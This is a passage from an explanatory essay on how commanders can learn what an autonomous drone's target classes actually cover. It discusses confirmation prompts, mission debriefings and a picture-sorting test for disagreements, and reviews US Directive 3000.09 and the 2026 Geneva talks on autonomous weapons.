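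These exchanges take time, and most interfaces try to reach agreement quickly. In 2025, however, Mert İnan and colleagues proposed slowing dialogue systems down with "positive friction", such as having the system state an assumption or ask a probing question before it continues. A preview could display "Motorcycles will not count as vehicles. Continue?" This interruption is worthwhile because the commander might well say no, whereas "All vehicles will be followed. Continue?" would only add a click.

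### Before and after the mission

A more general objection to showing operators more information is that reading explanations during a mission takes up some of the limited attention that armed forces use autonomy partly to save. If communications are jammed, the explanations may not arrive at all.

One option is to share information at quieter times, before and after the mission. Suppose a commander uses a drone's software to plan a mission in which the drone will fly out for an hour and search for an hour, then stay if it has found its target and move on if it hasn't. Forty-five minutes in, the commander knows roughly where the drone is and what it will do next without receiving a message. A debriefing after the mission can cover any surprises.

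This reply works especially well for class boundaries, which are more stable than a drone's minute-by-minute position. "Vehicle" should cover the same things in the afternoon as it did in the morning, unless someone changes the detector, the wording or the threshold. The commander can learn before take-off that the label excludes motorcycles. The screen then needs only a brief reminder, such as "vehicles (no motorcycles)", because people forget and the officer who learned it may have gone off shift.

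The evidence for debriefing comes from human teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants and found that debriefings improved performance by an average of about 25 per cent over a control group. The 2018 proposal to treat machine transparency in the same way included predictions for future experiments but no results.

A debriefing could also provide feedback that was missing during the mission. Software could play back footage of everything that left the village without a drone following it. That would be too late to follow the first motorcycle, but the order could be corrected for the next day.

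### Sorting the same cases separately

Before a mission, a commander and a machine could take a more direct test, modeled on Shattuck's situation reports but using pictures. The reports exposed differences between officers because each officer answered alone, about events that the plan did not cover.

Someone other than the commander, perhaps the executive officer, would choose about twenty pictures that are new to both the commander and the machine. Some would show ordinary cars, but most would show borderline cases for that area, such as tractors, handcarts, wrecks and motorcycles with trailers. The commander would mark each one "follow" or "don't follow". The machine would sort the same pictures using the detector, search words and threshold that the drones will use in flight. Neither set of answers would appear until both were complete, because people tend to find an answer convincing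 when it is the only one they see. The screen would then show only the disagreements.

"Follow or don't follow?" is a better question than "Is this a vehicle?" because a commander may want a drone to follow a horse and cart without thinking of it as a vehicle. Asking the first question would reveal a problem with the wording of the order, which the commander could then fix.

The choice of pictures matters more than their number. If commander and machine disagree about a share *d* of the kind of case in the sample, the chance that *n* pictures show at least one disagreement is:

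1 − (1 − d)^n

If the disagreement rate is 10 per cent, twenty pictures have about an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one disagreement. If a well-informed officer picks awkward cases with a 30 per cent disagreement rate, eight pictures have about a 94 per cent chance. Agreement on all twenty pictures proves less than it may seem to, because it would still happen about 5 per cent of the time if the disagreement rate on such cases were about 14 per cent.

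Some disagreements will be slips, since people don't always give the same answer twice. The software should ask the commander about each disagreement again before anyone changes the class. Shattuck also had officers compare their reasoning when they had chosen the same action. Comparing reasoning is harder with a detector, but the officer running the check could alter a picture slightly, such as by taking the wheels off a wreck, and see whether the commander and the detector still agree.

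"Civilian structure" needs written cases as well as pictures, because a building's status depends on its use. One case might describe a school with a mortar crew in the yard. A commander could say how to treat it, but software that has only roof outlines could not take the mortar crew into account. That failure would show that the label implies more than the software can determine.

The commander would need less than two minutes to go through twenty pictures at five seconds each. More of the effort would go into choosing the cases and repeating the process after a software update or a move to a region with different vehicles. Nobody seems to have tested the method with a machine. Shattuck's exercise is encouraging, but it involved sixteen company commanders and concerned differences over tactics. A commander in a hurry might also click through the pictures as carelessly as through a preview.

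### What official rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in the version that took effect in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators of such weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The Straits Times describes this standard as well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status.

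The directive does not require a display to show what a class covers. "Follow vehicles leaving village" is readily understandable, so a preview could satisfy the directive's wording on interfaces and still hide a mismatch. The training requirement is more promising, because commanders and operators are supposed to understand the capabilities and limits of a system's autonomy. An instructor could reasonably treat the omission of motorcycles from the class as one of those limits, but the directive doesn't mention class boundaries. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the reconnaissance drones over the village.

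According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In a letter a week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. It recommended tighter definitions of weapon types, such as "semi-autonomous", rather than of the objects that a weapon looks for.

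The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public. In the weeks before November's Geneva conference, Outlook India still described the directive as requiring appropriate human judgement.

In targeting doctrine approved in April, the Pentagon envisions systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, The Straits Times reported. The operator might never have a preview to approve, so any check of the system's classes would have to come earlier. The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI, but they come from a 2021 memo and do not have the force of an instruction. A congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with those tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A rule about labels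 would probably need more force than a memo has.

International rules are further off, as the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts instead have two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The outcome does not require anyone to show operators what a class covers.

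The subject could still come up in the next two years. Autonomous weapons attack whatever matches predefined characteristics, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know which target a weapon will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. An operator who is wrong about what a target class includes can't predict what the weapon will attack, even if it works as its developers intended. Whether the prohibition would cover such hidden mismatches depends on whether negotiators judge predictability by what the developer can predict or by what the operator can.
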